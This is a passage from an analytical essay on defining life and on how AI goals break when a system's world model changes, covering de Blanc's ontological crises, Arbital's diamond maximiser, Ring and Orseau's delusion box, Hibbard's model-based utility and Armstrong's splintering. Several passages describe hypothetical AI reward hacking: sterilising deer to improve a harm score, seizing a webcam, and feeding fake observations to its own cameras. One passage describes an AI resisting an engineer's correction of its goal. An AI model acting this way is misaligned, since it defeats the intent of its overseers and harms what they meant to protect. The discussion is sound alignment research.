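The word "capable" causes similar difficulty. Joyce's laboratory built a molecular system that can evolve and contains all the information it needs to do so. Joyce hesitated to call it life because it had not yet evolved any new function, and admitted that it is hard to say how capable of evolving a system must be.

Papers on AI stretch the terms further. In *Analyzing Advanced AI Systems Against Definitions of Life and Consciousness*, Alavi, Akhoundi and Kouchmeshki (2025) apply criteria for life from NASA, a dictionary and the biochemist Daniel Koshland to AI systems. They reinterpret energy as computing power and reproduction as the cloning of models. If "reproduction" can mean copying a file, the words of a definition place few limits on what it covers.

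For the reserve's system, NASA's definition would replace the learned function $L$ with a product,

$$L(x) = S(x)\,C(x)\,D(x),$$

where $S$, $C$ and $D$ are each 1 if the thing is self-sustaining, chemical and capable of Darwinian evolution, and 0 if not. Unless engineers can calculate these three values from measurements, the system has to learn them from examples. It then has three learned categories where it used to have one, and each can drift. The written principles that developers give language models raise the same issue, since the model has to apply their words.

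Defining life by a measurement might end this regress, but the definition would match what the managers meant less closely. For example, they might count a sample as living if it forms a visible colony within five days on a particular jelly at a particular temperature. Different laboratories would then mostly agree. However, the test would exclude deer, as well as microbes that nobody has been able to grow in a laboratory.

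People also tend to overrule such a test when they find its result hard to believe. When NASA's Viking landers tested Martian soil in 1976, one experiment gave a result that was supposed to indicate life. Other experiments on board conflicted with it, and scientists judged the result inconclusive. They were probably right, but they relied on judgement that was not part of any single test.

#### Unforeseen cases

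The philosopher Friedrich Waismann named this problem "open texture" in his 1945 essay *Verifiability*. He asked what we would say if a creature that seemed to be a cat grew to a gigantic size or came back to life after dying. No rule for the word "cat" covers such a creature, because nobody had any reason to provide for one. Waismann distinguished open texture from vagueness. "Heap" is vague because people already hesitate over ordinary piles of sand, and they could remove the vagueness by agreeing on a number of grains. "Gold" has a precise use, but a substance might still turn up that passes every test for gold and also emits a new kind of radiation. A more exact rule would settle that case, but other unforeseen cases could still arise.

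One objection is that a definition of life could cover unforeseen cases if biologists discovered what all living things fundamentally have in common and based the definition on that. Once chemists had discovered that water is H₂O, for example, they could classify liquids that nobody had yet encountered, including ones on distant planets.

This objection shows that open texture need not cause trouble in practice where a good theory is available, although a revision of physics can change the terms in which the theory is stated. Biology does not yet have such a theory of life. *Life's mechanism* (2020), which defends a definition, acknowledges that scientists have observed only one type of life, which may be unusual. Benner says in *Q&A* that if we met talking beings made of pure energy, we would revise NASA's definition at once to include them. Although Benner thinks such beings are impossible,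 the remark shows that the definition reflects current beliefs and that its supporters would change it if those beliefs changed.

#### Sorting that nobody chose

The metabolic definition in the table shows how this happens. The managers could check it against thousands of pictures of animals, plants and boulders and then adopt it. They might not realize that it also commits them to protecting fire, because none of the pictures shows a fire.

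*Life's mechanism* reasonably argues that a definition of "dog" can have awkward exceptions and still let people tell dogs from wolves with high confidence. Similarly, if nearly everything in the reserve is a typical animal, plant or stone, a simple definition of life will nearly always give the right answer, which is a good reason to use one for routine work. But accuracy on typical cases is weak evidence of accuracy on unusual ones, and a rare error can be serious if it concerns a hillside of soil.

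Lawyers might also defend fixed rules by arguing that people who adopt a rule accept even its unforeseen consequences in return for decisions they can predict and challenge. If the managers took this view, they would keep the cellular definition whatever it turned out to cover, so they would have to accept that bacteria are living organisms and stop disinfecting the troughs. If they made an exception for bacteria instead, the definition would no longer be fixed.

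#### Systems that create new cases

A system with control over its surroundings can create odd cases as well as encounter them. Suppose the reserve's system uses NASA's definition and tries to minimise harm to living things. A herd of sterilised deer can't evolve, so the deer fall outside the definition, like the mule, and later injuries to them no longer count. If the harm of sterilisation itself is small, the system can improve its score by sterilising the herd, even though the deer would be as healthy as before.

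Experiments on self-copying programs have crossed the boundary in a similar way, without anyone planning it. Hintze tested whether language models can satisfy the Darwinian definition once the word "chemical" is dropped. In one set-up, a short program trains a very small language model to write out the program's own text, and the model's occasional mistakes serve as mutations. Hintze followed one lineage for three generations, sampling 20 offspring from each model. Between 14 and 15 of every 20 were exact copies, and every mutation was fatal because it broke the code. After Hintze added comments, which the computer ignores, a harmless misspelling appeared in one of them, and all 20 of that mutant's offspring inherited it. The programs therefore reproduced with inherited variation. Five of nine leading language models wrote a working program of this kind when asked, so producing one did not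 require a specialist.

In another set-up, the program copied the model's weights directly and added random changes to them. Hintze ran 100 populations at the highest of four mutation rates, and most died out. Twelve survived through a two-character change to the code that turned the rest of the mutating instruction into a comment, after which they copied themselves perfectly. Without variation they could not evolve, so they no longer met the definition of life.

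Whether any of these programs was ever alive again depends on how one reads "self-sustaining". They ran inside an environment that executed the code and sampled the models, and Hintze compares this environment to a virus's host cell. This dependence would count against them on Joyce's reading. Joyce denies that RNA evolving in a test tube is alive if it relies on proteins that evolved elsewhere, and the programs relied on software that people had written.

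Biologists are also producing new cases. In *Living Things Are Not Machines (Also, They Totally Are)*, Levin discusses beings that are part natural and part engineered, and asks whether something made half of human cells and half of circuitry is a machine or a form of life. Levin thinks the question has no answer if we insist on a sharp line.

The natural objection to this premise is that designers can keep a system away from strange cases, or have it stop and ask when it meets one. Where this is possible, the argument is much weaker, because the definition only has to cover cases people have already considered.

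### Whether to define life at all

Some philosophers of biology think that trying to define life is a mistake. Machery (2012), in *Why I stopped worrying about the definition of life*, argues that the task is either impossible or pointless, depending on which concept of life is meant.

Machery argues that if a definition of life is meant to capture the everyday concept, psychology gives little hope of success. People recognise typical members of a category faster and more reliably than unusual ones, which would be surprising if they were checking each against a list of necessary conditions. They also don't take longer to process "murder" than "kill", as they should if the mind stored murder as killing plus further conditions. The leading theories hold that people compare a thing with a typical member, with remembered examples, or with a rough theory of what explains its features. If any of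 these theories is right, no fixed set of conditions captures people's judgements. One could make a definition fit by discarding the judgements that conflict with it, but there would be many ways to do so and no obvious reason to prefer one.

If life is a scientific concept, defining it may be possible, but there will be too many definitions. Researchers on the origin of life want an undemanding definition that applies to the simplest early systems. Researchers who build artificial life need a demanding one, or critics will say that their creations aren't really alive. A Darwinian definition works in a laboratory, where scientists can watch molecules evolve, but is of little use for a probe that spends a few months on Mars. Machery sees no reason to expect these fields to agree on a definition, and so no point in asking which definition is true.

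The philosopher Carol Cleland also opposes defining life, but for a different reason. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she holds that every definition presupposes a theory. Alchemists classed several liquids, including nitric acid, as kinds of "water", and defining the word more carefully would not have corrected them without a theory of molecules. Cleland fears that a premature definition would lead scientists to overlook unfamiliar life, so she recommends tentative criteria instead. Unlike Machery, she leaves open the possibility that a future theory will settle the matter.

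Bich and Green (2016), in *Is defining life pointless?*, defend a more modest role for definitions. They accept that there is no consensus on necessary and sufficient conditions for life, but argue that definitions can guide research without one. A laboratory can use a definition to decide what to build, what to measure and when an experiment has succeeded. According to a book excerpt in Quanta Magazine, NASA can use whatever definition helps it design a good machine for finding life on other planets, while physicians use a different one to separate life from death. Some philosophers, according to the excerpt, regard this approach as a cop-out.

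Bich and Green's position is compatible with much of Machery's. Machery shows that different fields need different definitions, and Bich and Green reply that this is no reason to give up definitions. Neither view gives the reserve's managers a ready-made answer. When they said "living organisms", they were using the everyday concept, which Machery argues nobody can define. If they borrow a scientific definition, they get one designed for another purpose, such as exploring Mars.

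People deciding what deserves protection could follow Bich and Green's example and write a definition for that purpose. In that case, biology might not be the best place to start. Most people kill bacteria to keep things clean without qualms, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, and in many discussions life is valued only because it comes with something else, such as sentience, the capacity to feel.

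### Where fixed definitions work, and what they cost

A fixed definition works well in a closed domain, where people also fix what it applies to. Machery accepts that "prime number" has a definition, and no discovery will turn up a number that is neither prime nor not prime. The managers can create something similar by putting numbered tags on 400 oaks and telling the system to protect the tagged trees. New knowledge about bacteria or viruses then doesn't change what the system protects. But the system ignores every seedling that sprouts after the tagging, and somebody has to replace the tags that fall off.

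**Filtered inputs** extend this approach to a less orderly world. The managers could have the system act only on things that match one of 300 listed species, and pass everything else to a ranger. If the filter works, the system never has to decide whether a virus is alive. But the filter is itself a classifier with a boundary. It would probably stop a virus, which looks like nothing on the list, but it might let through a convincing mechanical newt. A stricter filter would stop more strange things, but it would also send the ranger many ordinary insects.

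In other cases, people settle a boundary by decision. Once machines could keep a patient's breathing and circulation going long after they would otherwise have stopped, physicians had to decide when to declare the patient dead. They adopted the irreversible loss of all brain function as the criterion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a decision rather than a discovery, since the facts about dying bodies had not changed. The criterion gave hospitals a workable rule, though such a rule depends on people continuing to accept it.

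Legal lists combine a definite boundary with a procedure for changing it. Britain's Animals (Scientific Procedures) Act of 1986, which regulates experiments on animals, originally protected only vertebrates. It also gave ministers the power to add invertebrates, so the list could change as scientists learned more about what these animals feel. Ministers added the common octopus in 1993, and the Act's protection expanded to all cephalopods, including squid and cuttlefish, in 2013.

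This procedure took seven years to cover the octopus and 27 to cover the squid. The reserve's system might encounter a thousand unfamiliar kinds of microbe in an afternoon. For an amended list to work there, the system would have to recognise which of them the list does not cover and leave them alone until the managers decided. Leaving them alone could also do harm, because one of them may be killing the oaks while the managers decide.

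## What happens to a goal when the system's picture of the world changes

Even a list that the managers keep up to date works only while the system's world model contains the things on it, such as oaks and newts. A system that keeps learning may replace its model with one built from different parts. If its goal still refers to the old parts, the system can't rank its options until it restates the goal in terms of the new ones. De Blanc called this an ontological crisis.

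De Blanc's first example is an agent that has learned classical physics and whose goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which depends on how atoms move. When the agent switches to quantum physics, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects, and its new ontology may not include them at all. People can go through something similar. *Ontological Crisis*, a glossary entry on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI, gives the example of a believer who loses faith in God and finds that many of their old motives no longer make sense.

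### Translating the old goal

De Blanc's method keeps the old utility function unchanged and translates each new state into old terms. The old utility function $U$ assigns a number to each state in $O_0$, the set of states in the old ontology. If a map $\phi$ takes each state in the new set, $O_1$, to a state in $O_0$, then the composed function $U\circ\phi$, which applies $\phi$ first and then $U$, assigns a number to each new state.

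A new state may not match any single old state, so $\phi$ returns a probability for each of them. The value of a new state $s$ is then an average of old values, weighted by these probabilities:

$$(U\circ\phi)(s)=\sum_{o\in O_0}\phi(o\mid s)\,U(o).$$

The remaining task is to choose $\phi$. De Blanc works with small models with a finite number of hidden states. At each step, the agent acts, the model moves to a new hidden state, and the agent receives an observation that depends on that state. For each action $x$, a matrix $T^x$ gives the probabilities of moving from one state to another, and a matrix $A$ gives the probability of each observation in each state. Both models use the same actions and observations.

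De Blanc requires $\phi$ to depend only on the structure of the two models, not the names of their states. If the models are identical apart from the names, $\phi$ should match them exactly, and if they are nearly identical, it should match them nearly exactly. The last requirement matters most because both models describe the same world and so should resemble each other.

To meet these requirements, de Blanc adds a second map, $\phi^{-1}$, from old states to new ones, and looks for the pair of maps that best lets each model simulate the other. For example, suppose we translate the new model's current state into the old model with $\phi$, apply the old model's matrix for an action, and translate the result back with $\phi^{-1}$. The answer should be close to what the new model predicts directly for that action. The same should hold in the other direction, and the two models should also agree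 about observations.

De Blanc measures the error with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution $Q$ approximates another distribution $P$:

$$D(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_i p_i\ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}.$$

It is zero if the two are the same. If $P$ gives two outcomes equal chances and $Q$ gives them 90 and 10 per cent, the divergence is about 0.51. If $Q$ rules out something that $P$ allows, the divergence is infinite. For matrices, de Blanc adds up the divergences of the columns, and then chooses $\phi$ and $\phi^{-1}$ to minimise

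$$\sum_x D(T_1^x\,\|\,\phi^{-1}T_0^x\phi)+D(A_1\,\|\,A_0\phi)+\sum_x D(T_0^x\,\|\,\phi T_1^x\phi^{-1})+D(A_0\,\|\,A_1\phi^{-1}).$$

The two terms with $A$ follow the description in de Blanc's text. The printed formula has an extra factor in each that is incompatible with the matrix dimensions.

### The corridor

De Blanc tested the method on an agent in a corridor. The agent can step left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or somewhere between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It first believes that the corridor has four places, then learns that it has five. Most people would expect the agent to keep aiming for the right end.

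A simple search program, which starts from random values and keeps making small improvements, produced this map:

| New place | Old left end | Old second place | Old third place | Old right end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left end | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Middle | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Fourth | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Right end | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each row gives the probabilities, rounded to two decimal places, that a new place corresponds to each of the old ones. The map sends each new end to the matching old end, the new second and fourth places to the old second and third, and the new middle place to each of those two with probability about one half. The composed utility is therefore 1 at the right end and 0 everywhere else, as expected.

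The two models can't simulate each other perfectly. Suppose the agent is in the second of the five places and steps right to the third. Translating to the old model puts the agent in the old second place, and the step takes it to the old third. Translating back with $\phi^{-1}$ then gives the third of the five places, the correct answer, a probability of only about 28 per cent and the fourth about 72 per cent. De Blanc observes that translating from one model to the other and back nearly recovers the starting point. This is true of most places, but the middle of the five comes back as itself only 28 per cent of the time and otherwise nearly always as one of its neighbours.

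These errors don't affect the agent's goal, because its sensors single out the right end of the corridor in both models. They would matter if the agent had wanted to stand in the second of the four places, because the same map would give the second of the five places a value of 1 and the middle place a value of about one half.

De Blanc acknowledges that the method is ad hoc, works only for one class of models, and becomes impractical to compute for large ones. The search program settled on several different solutions, and the published map is the best of ten runs. The paper leaves open what to do if someone replaces the agent's sensors or motors, if the two models divide time differently, or if their states are continuous. De Blanc also suggests finding out how people reinterpret their own values, and presents the method as a way to start the discussion.

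In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, a forum discussion from 2011, one reader argues that changing ontologies raises so many hard philosophical questions that looking for an algorithm is at least premature. Another asks why de Blanc chose the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which changes if one swaps $P$ and $Q$. The asymmetry is reasonable here, because the criterion always treats a model's own predictions as $P$ and the translated ones as $Q$, so it heavily penalizes a translation for ruling out something the model expects. The first objection is harder to answer, as a case from the reserve illustrates.

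### Half a virus

Suppose the reserve's system examines samples of pond water. In its old ontology, a sample is either "living" or "not living", and its goal gives a value of 1 to preserving a living sample and 0 to preserving any other. In its new ontology, a sample is a cell, a virus or a mineral. Suppose also that $\phi$ sends the cell to "living", the mineral to "not living", and the virus to each with a probability of one half:

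| | Cell | Virus | Mineral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "living" | 1 | ½ | 0 |
| Probability of "not living" | 0 | ½ | 1 |
| Value under $U\circ\phi$ | 1 | ½ | 0 |

The system would now sacrifice one cell to save three viruses, although nobody decided that a virus is worth half a cell.

The figure of one half could come from a fact unrelated to what the managers value. Suppose the system leaves each sample overnight and records whether its contents have multiplied. In the old model, living samples always multiply and other samples never do. Viruses multiply only if host cells are present, and half of the virus samples contain some. The term that compares $A_1$ with $A_0\phi$ is then zero exactly when $\phi$ gives the virus a one-half probability of being "living". If three-quarters of the virus samples contained host cells, the same term would be zero at three-quarters. The other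 terms can shift the figure, but they also measure only how well the models predict each other.

The system may already know everything about viruses that bears on the question, and no further experiment would reveal that a virus belonged to one of the old states all along. The one half therefore differs from ordinary uncertainty, such as a doctor's uncertainty about whether a patient has an infection, which a test can resolve. Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, an article in an online reference work on AI alignment, recommends that when a goal could match several things in the new model, the system should ask its programmers which one they meant, especially if the answers would lead to different plans. It should not pursue a mixture weighted by probability, which is what $U\circ\phi$ amounts to here.

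Averaging restricts the translated goal in two other ways. First, every new value lies between the lowest and highest old values. If the old model recognised only healthy, injured and dead deer, with death as the worst state, the translated goal can't rank months of severe pain as worse than death, even if the managers would. Second, any two new states with the same translation have the same value. Suppose the system used to grade an oak's health in whole numbers from 0 to 9, now measures it in tenths, and translates by rounding down. An improvement from 6.0 to 6.9 then adds no value, while one from 6.9 to 7.0 counts as a full grade. A map that divided 6.9 between grades 6 and 7 would smooth out the step, but the criterion would select that map only if it also improved prediction.

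A system may often have more information than the structure of its old and new models provides. Someone who learns that heat is the motion of molecules also learns which motions go with which temperatures, and someone who sees cells in a deer's blood through a microscope also learns how deer and cells are related. Such links make it easy to translate the concept of a deer into the new model. They help less with viruses, which had no place of their own in the old model.

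### The diamond maximiser

Arbital discusses a goal that seems exact, to set aside the vagueness of "living organism", which may seem to cause the trouble with viruses. The goal is to turn as much of the universe as possible into diamond, measured by counting the carbon atoms that are each bonded to four other carbon atoms. The agent pursuing this goal has unlimited computing power and no rivals.

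Even so, the agent's designers may not know what the universe is ultimately made of. If they define a carbon atom by its six protons and a proton by its quarks, quarks may turn out to consist of something else. Arbital calls this the problem of the unknown substrate. The designers may also be unable to find diamond in the agent's model, even if they know exactly what diamond is. This is the problem of the unknown representation.

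The second problem is easiest to see in AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computer program that might be generating its observations. A program that correctly predicts the agent's webcam data may contain a detailed model of every atom in the room. However, the designers don't know how the program stores that model, and no general rule would let them count the diamonds represented in an arbitrary program. They understand only the program's output, because it has to match the webcam data. They could tell the agent to maximise pictures of diamonds, but then it could take control of the webcam and show itself pictures.

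Arbital therefore describes hypothetical designers who know about atoms but not atomic nuclei. They restrict the agent to hypotheses about universes made of classical atoms. In each hypothesis, the number 6 marks a carbon atom, and a list records the atoms bonded to it. The agent measures the diamond in any possible future by counting the 6s bonded to exactly four other 6s. The designers also give the agent a fixed rule for working out what its webcam would show in each universe.

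The agent then observes experiments that reveal nuclei and quantum effects. A person with the same goal would presumably conclude that a carbon atom is a nucleus with six protons, surrounded by electrons, and would keep making diamonds. The agent can't reach this conclusion because none of its hypotheses contains a nucleus. The simplest explanation available to it is that the universe consists of classical atoms, some of which form an enormous computer that simulates quantum physics and sends the results to the webcam.

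The agent acts on the hypothesis that its world is a computer simulation. It doesn't count the diamonds in a jeweller's window, because they would be simulated, and instead tries to increase the number of diamonds in the universe outside the computer. Arbital says it isn't obvious what the agent would do in practice.

One can describe the agent's condition equally well as a false belief or as a strange preference. An agent that gives zero probability to every universe made of quarks acts the same way as one that believes in such universes but assigns them all equal value. Either way, its choices depend only on universes where carbon atoms are fundamental.

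The atoms-only agent predicts its observations well and keeps planning, so an ontological crisis would not make it harmless by destroying its ability to understand the world, a possibility mentioned on LessWrong. An agent whose goal no longer applies to anything nearby can still have reasons to act if it assigns even a small probability to a world where the goal applies.

How quickly people notice the problem also matters. If the reserve's system stopped protecting all animals after a change of model, the rangers would notice within days. If it kept protecting adult newts but gave their eggs a tenth of their former value, the rangers might not find out until the population had collapsed.

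### Why the problem comes before new physics

Designers today know about quantum mechanics, so they would not make this particular mistake. But physicists have relied on quantum fields for less than a century, and the next theory may replace them. Arbital also gives a reason to expect the difficulty well before a system makes any discovery in physics: the system may find a more efficient way to represent what it already knows.

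A practical system could not model the world atom by atom. It would use several levels of description, such as wings when it designs an aircraft and atoms when it does chemistry. It could change how it represents diamonds to save computation, even if its beliefs about what diamonds are made of stay the same.

The same thing could happen to the reserve's system. Suppose it first keeps a separate record for each of 60 deer, then finds it can predict the herd's movements almost as well, with far less computation, from a map showing the average number of deer in each of 200 hectares. The goal adds up the harm to every $x$ in the model for which $L(x)$ is 1. After the change, the model contains hectares with an average of 0.3 deer each. A hectare is not a living organism, so the deer drop out of the sum, although the system has learned no new fact about deer.

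Engineers could repair this case with a rule that converts the map back into numbers of deer if they noticed the change, but in a learned model they might not notice it. If a goal had been defined by the direction of one of the features that Ge and colleagues tracked, it would probably have stopped referring to that feature early in training, when most of the features changed direction.

### Goals about observations and goals about the world

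Designers could protect a goal from changes of ontology by defining it in terms of the system's inputs, since its cameras deliver the same kind of data whatever it comes to believe about the world. AIXI takes this approach when it maximises the numbers arriving through a reward channel. De Blanc considers this solution and rejects it because designers want an agent to change the world outside it. A reward signal is only a stand-in for those changes, and it may be easier for the agent to manipulate than the world.

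Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, study this danger with an imaginary device called a delusion box, which lets an agent rewrite its own observations before they reach it. Consider an agent whose rewards lie between 0 and 1. With the box, it can give itself a reward of 1 at every step. Without it, the agent expects an average reward of $\bar r$. If the agent believes that the box exists with probability $P$, using it is worth at least $P$ on average, and ignoring it is worth at most $P\bar r+(1-P)$. The agent will therefore use the box once

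$$P>\frac{1}{2-\bar r}.$$

If the system expects an average of 0.5 from honest work, it will use the box by the time it is more than two-thirds sure that the box exists. It can become sure enough by exploring.

Ring and Orseau argue that an agent that seeks a particular series of observations would also use the box, as would one that tries to predict its observations correctly. Only an agent that tries to learn as much as possible would not use it consistently, because it learns nothing from observations it has written itself. They give arguments for these results but mostly not full proofs. In the reserve, a system rewarded for images of healthy deer could keep its goal through every change of ontology, but the goal would no longer be about deer. The system could play old recordings to its own cameras while the herd starved.

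Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposes a way to make the goal concern the world even though the agent has to learn its own model. Hibbard's illustration is a pair of dogs in another room. Their owner can't see or hear them, but judges that they are resting and reasonably happy, and values this on the strength of a mental model. An artificial agent could do the same in two steps, first inferring a model from its history of actions and observations and then calculating utility from the model:

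$$u(h)=\sum_z P(z\mid h,q)\,u_q(h,z).$$

Here $h$ is the history, $q$ is the most probable model given that history, and $z$ is a possible sequence of the model's internal states. If the reserve's system assigns a probability of 0.9 to a live newt being under the mud, and a live newt has a value of 1, the system's utility is 0.9 whatever the cameras show. Playing recordings to the cameras would not make the newt more likely to be alive.

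Hibbard demonstrates the approach on two simple examples but doesn't prove that it works in general. The approach also brings back the problem that observation-based goals avoid. The agent learns its model only after the designers have finished, so they can't say in advance which internal states stand for newts.

### Rebinding

The designers have to describe what they mean and leave the system to find it. In Hibbard's approach, a goal starts as a set of specifications, such as texts, images or mathematical descriptions, which the agent matches to structures in the model it has learned. This requires some knowledge of the environment, and designers of agents for the physical world know enough to try, since they can describe people, buildings or crop yields. If a specification matches nothing in the model, the agent fails or keeps searching.

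The same idea suggests a way to rebind a goal, which means restating it in a new ontology so that it still concerns what was meant. Arbital sketches how this might work for carbon. A program could search the model for a kind of thing that bonds to four others like it in a tetrahedral arrangement, whatever its label in the model, and repeat the search every time the model changed. The designers would need to understand the general form of the model, but not know in advance where carbon appears in it.

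Arbital describes commonsense rebinding as an open problem with no known formula. De Blanc's criterion gives a formula for small models of a particular kind, but it can classify viruses in a way that nobody chose.

A description can also match the wrong thing, or several things at once. A specification made of photographs and measurements of newts might match a convincing mechanical newt. Even a perfect search can't settle whether to count something that has only some of the original's features, such as carbon-14 or a chimpanzee, because that depends on what the designers value.

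Hibbard shows that, under some common assumptions, an agent would not choose to modify its utility function even if it could. This is reassuring if the main worry is that the system will rewrite its own goal, but it does little about ontological crises, in which the utility function stays the same and what it refers to changes. A system that protected its utility function might even resist an engineer who wanted to correct what it had matched "newt" to.

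Arbital suggests that the system ask its managers about ambiguous cases, but to do that it must know who the managers are. If its goal describes them in terms of the old ontology, it may have to work out what "manager" refers to in the new one before it can ask about "virus". Arbital gives the example of an agent that looks for programmers made of carbon atoms and finds only quantum fields. The designers could instead identify the managers by a particular keyboard or camera, but then the system would lose track of them when somebody replaced that device.

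### Whether the crisis is an artefact of the examples

The kind of agent Arbital describes always keeps the same ontology. Its designers give it a fixed set of hypotheses and a goal that applies to all of them, so the goal always yields an answer. When the evidence becomes strange, the agent either finds a strange hypothesis within the set or makes worse and worse predictions. Nothing in the agent breaks down, so on this view "crisis" is the wrong word.

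This describes the agent correctly but does not help its designers. The atoms-only agent's utility function remains well defined throughout, yet the agent stops caring about every diamond they could show it. The designers could start it with a wider set of hypotheses. De Blanc expects that, in practice, an agent would consider many ontologies at once, and that a program would translate the utility function from one of them to all the others before anyone switched the agent on. This would prevent a crisis during operation, but someone would still need a good translation method that worked even for ontologies no programmer had inspected.

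The system still needs the map $\phi$ even if it can predict with any model and judges the results only in its original terms. It must convert each predicted state into those terms before judging it, and $\phi$ is that conversion.

Economists have studied how people should revise their beliefs when they become aware of possibilities they had never considered. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) explains a theory, published by Karni and Vierø in 2013, in which a person can either draw finer distinctions among the possibilities they already knew or add new ones. When new possibilities are added, the old ones keep their relative probabilities, a rule known as reverse Bayesianism. Suppose the reserve's system gives a 60 per cent probability that drought is killing an oak and a 40 per cent probability that beetles are. If it then learns of a fungus and gives it 20 per cent, drought falls to 48 and beetles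 to 32, so drought is still one and a half times as likely as beetles.

The theory offers less help with goals. According to *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (2025), one of the theory's key axioms is that attitudes to risk do not change as awareness grows. This preserves a person's preferences among familiar gambles, but it doesn't determine how much a newly discovered kind of outcome is worth. The system could adjust all its probabilities correctly and still have no value assigned to the fungus, even though the fungus is a living organism.

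One reader raises a more far-reaching objection in the comments on Arbital's article. The reader points out that serious proposals for specifying an AI's goal define it indirectly, through what the AI perceives, much as a child learns a language, rather than by attaching words to parts of a ready-made ontology. A system that learned from experience what a "programmer" is could use the same method to identify programmers under a new physical theory. More likely, its idea of a programmer would adjust automatically along with its other beliefs. In a later comment, the reader adds that the philosopher Nick Bostrom had independently raised the same objection, and suggests that the problem may be an artefact of the diamond example. Diamond is so easy to define that people are tempted to write the definition directly into a model of the world, which everyone agrees would fail for realistic goals.

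The objection is strong where a category has clear members. People who learn that their friends are made of cells, and the cells of atoms, usually go on caring about their friends. Arbital mentions people who feel that a universe of mere atoms leaves no room for love or meaning, and interprets their distress as a failure to find what they value in the new description. Most people seem to recover from this distress or never feel it. A system that learned about deer from thousands of pictures, field reports and conversations would still have many ways to recognise them after it learned about cells.

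The commenter agrees that getting an agent to care about things in the real world is a genuine problem, and objects mainly to this way of describing it. Part of the problem remains even when a system learns its goal from experience. The method it used to learn "living organism" will give some answer for viruses, just as $\phi$ did, but the managers' examples may not have determined what that answer should be.

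Such a system may not even contain a separate utility function that could fail. *General agents contain world models* discusses a theorem by the statistician Leonard Savage, under which anyone who chooses consistently behaves as if they were maximising a utility function relative to some model of the world. Observers may be able to fit a utility function and a world model even to an agent that acts at random, so a system that can be described this way doesn't necessarily store a goal in one place and an ontology in another. De Blanc's agent can't plan until something has translated its goal, so its designers at least find out that they have a decision to make. A trained network would go on producing scores for viruses, and the managers might never learn that there was a decision to make.

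## When an old category has several possible successors

The managers could discover that they had a decision to make by looking for other ways to restate the old goal. If two equally reasonable restatements give a virus different values, the old goal does not determine what a virus is worth. Armstrong's work on splintering turns this test into a formal definition.

### Models and refinements

In Armstrong's formalism, a model has three parts:

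$$M=\{F,E,Q\}.$$

$F$ is the set of features that the model uses to describe things, such as the colour of an object or the pressure of a gas. $E$ is the set of environments, which are the situations, described by their features, where the model is supposed to work. For Newtonian mechanics, $E$ excludes situations in which objects move at nearly the speed of light. $Q$ gives the probability $Q(E_1\mid E_2)$ that a situation belongs to the set $E_1$, given that it belongs to $E_2$.

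The formalism compares one imperfect model with the next and does not use a perfect final model. Armstrong's reason is that a general learner such as AIXI can move from classical to quantum physics without detecting anything unusual. It shifts probability from some programs to others, as it does after every observation, and nothing marks this shift as one that could disrupt a goal.

A new model $M^*=\{F^*,E^*,Q^*\}$ is a refinement of $M$ if it covers at least the same situations and does at least as well by some standard, such as accuracy or simplicity. A map $q$ connects the two. It takes a set of new environments, $E^*_0$, onto the old ones, so that every old environment has at least one new counterpart. It may have several. The ideal gas law treats all gases alike, so a litre of nitrogen and a litre of oxygen at the same temperature and pressure are a single environment in that model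 and two in a better one. To compare predictions, one translates the new model's probabilities into old terms,

$$Q^*_0(E_1\mid E_2)=Q^*\big(q^{-1}(E_1)\mid q^{-1}(E_2)\big),$$

where $q^{-1}(E_1)$ is the set of new environments that $q$ takes into $E_1$, and checks that $Q^*_0$ is at least as good as $Q$.

Now suppose a reward function $R$ gives a number to each old environment. A refactoring of $R$ is a reward function $R^*$ for the new model that gives the same numbers wherever the two models overlap:

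$$R^*(e^*)=R(q(e^*))\quad\text{for every } e^* \text{ in } E^*_0.$$

This resembles de Blanc's composed function $U\circ\phi$, but de Blanc's map gives every new state a value by turning it into a mixture of old states. Armstrong's equation places no condition on environments outside $E^*_0$, so refactorings can assign arbitrarily different values to a situation that has no counterpart in the old model.

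### Red cubes and blue eggs

Armstrong borrows an example from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. A system sorts smooth red cubes, which stay dark at night, from furry blue eggs, which glow. The old model describes only colour and texture, and the reward is the number of red objects. The new model adds shape and glow.

The obvious way to carry the reward over is to go on counting red objects. But counting smooth objects gives the same total, as does counting cubes or dark objects, because the four features always occur together. So does any weighted sum

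$$\alpha R_{\text{red}}+\beta R_{\text{smooth}}+\gamma R_{\text{cube}}+\delta R_{\text{dark}}$$

whose weights add up to 1. Some of these are strange. With weights of −1 for red, 1 for cube and ½ each for smooth and dark, a red cube still earns 1 and a blue egg still earns 0, although redness now counts against an object.

These formulas don't splinter the reward, because they all give the same result for every object that can occur. A more detailed model doesn't necessarily splinter it either. If the new model divides red into "red" and "reddish purple", the system can count both as the original red.

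Then a red cube with fur appears among a billion red cubes and a trillion blue eggs. It adds 1 to a count of red objects and nothing to a count of smooth ones, and the strange formula gives it ½. This single object, however rare, is enough to split the original reward into several that disagree.

The definition needs one more restriction. Suppose the new object is an ordinary red cube. The rule "count red objects, except that one" also satisfies Armstrong's equation, since the object did not exist in the old environments. If such rules were allowed, adding any new object or letting the system run for a few more seconds would splinter every reward. Armstrong therefore considers only natural refactorings, which match the old reward at least approximately and are simple to define from the new features. A refinement splinters a reward if it leaves two or more natural refactorings that disagree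 about situations that can occur. A more technical version also covers the case where no natural refactoring exists.

Much depends here on what "simple" and "approximately" mean, as Armstrong acknowledges, and whether a rule is simple depends on the features. If the reserve's system records temperature, "keep the newts from freezing" is a simple rule. If it records only how far the temperature is from normal, and not whether it is above or below, the rule needs extra information to distinguish a frost from a heatwave.

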